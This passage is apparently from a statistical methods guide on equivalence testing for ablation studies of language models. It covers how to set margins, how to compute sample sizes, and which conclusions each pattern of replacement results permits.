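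Combining this test with the conventional one gives four possible outcomes. With a margin of 2 points, 90% intervals could look like this:

| 90% interval for the difference | Outcome |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | Equivalent, no detectable difference |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Equivalent, although there is a detectable difference |
| 3 to 7 | Different and not equivalent |
| −3 to 4 | Undetermined |

*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, is an example of the second outcome. Four models' accuracy differed detectably between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, which is within the margin of 10.

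The margin has to be set first because it can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing tokens to different parts of a language model. Five of ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. The control, a different type of router, had a loss 0.025 to 0.041 lower. It fails the equivalence test at 0.03 but would pass at 0.05, so the wider margin would not distinguish the two types.

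The margin should be based on the size of the effect being explained. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7. In an ablation study where zeros lower the score by 40 points, a result within a 4-point margin would show that another replacement avoids at least nine tenths of the drop. Lakens suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical reason for a margin use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. This is feasible, but it gives smaller studies wider margins.

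An alternative is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For an observed difference $d$ with standard error $SE$, it is

$$|d|+1.645\,SE.$$

If a replacement lowers accuracy by 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.5, the smallest margin is about 1.4 points. Readers can then judge whether a difference of that size matters.

### How many inputs the test needs

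The number of inputs a test needs depends on how often the two conditions disagree on individual answers, which average scores don't show. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but exactly one version was right on 17.66% of the problems. An ablation can also change many answers but hardly affect accuracy, as swapping latent tokens did.

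To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, an experimenter needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

inputs, where $p_d$ is the share on which exactly one of the two conditions gives the right answer. For a disagreement of 17.66% and a margin of 2 points, this is about 3,780. Singh calculates 2,730 by using 0.842 instead of 1.282. That value gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of success, but both have to succeed, and the chance of that is only about 60%. The formula that Lakens gives makes this correction.

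Small benchmarks can therefore support only wide margins. If a replacement changed whether the answer was correct on 10% of the questions, the 191 questions of V\* would be enough for a margin of about 6.7 points, and the 3,000 questions of VisCoT for about 1.7. Estimating the interaction in a two-by-two design takes even more data because it combines four scores. If the scores have equal and independent errors, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times that of a difference between two scores.

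### From results to conclusions

In the table, "same" means equivalent to the intact score within a margin fixed in advance, and "lower" means lower by more than that margin. All rows except the last assume that the positive control detected content.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Zeros: same | The task needs neither the content nor the constant part of the activation. |
| Zeros: lower. No other replacement tested | Zeros disrupt the task, for an unknown reason. |
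| Zeros: lower. Mean or another input's value: same | The task does not need the content, and the fall came from using zeros. |
| Zeros and another input's value: lower. Several offsets: same | Lost content is a likely cause, but false information from the other input may contribute. |
| Zeros, another input's value and offset: all lower. Separate costs add up to the cost of zeros | The fall divides into a part from replacing the content and a part from the form, on the chosen scale. False information may still account for some of the first part. |
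| Zeros, another input's value and offset: all lower. Separate costs do not add up | Both changes matter, but the fall has no unique division. |
| Another input's value changes the answer in the way that input predicts | The content can influence the answer, though possibly through a normally dormant pathway. |
| The interval for the difference extends across a margin | The result is undetermined, and the test needs more inputs. |
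| Positive control: no fall | The test cannot detect content, so a preserved score supports no conclusion. |
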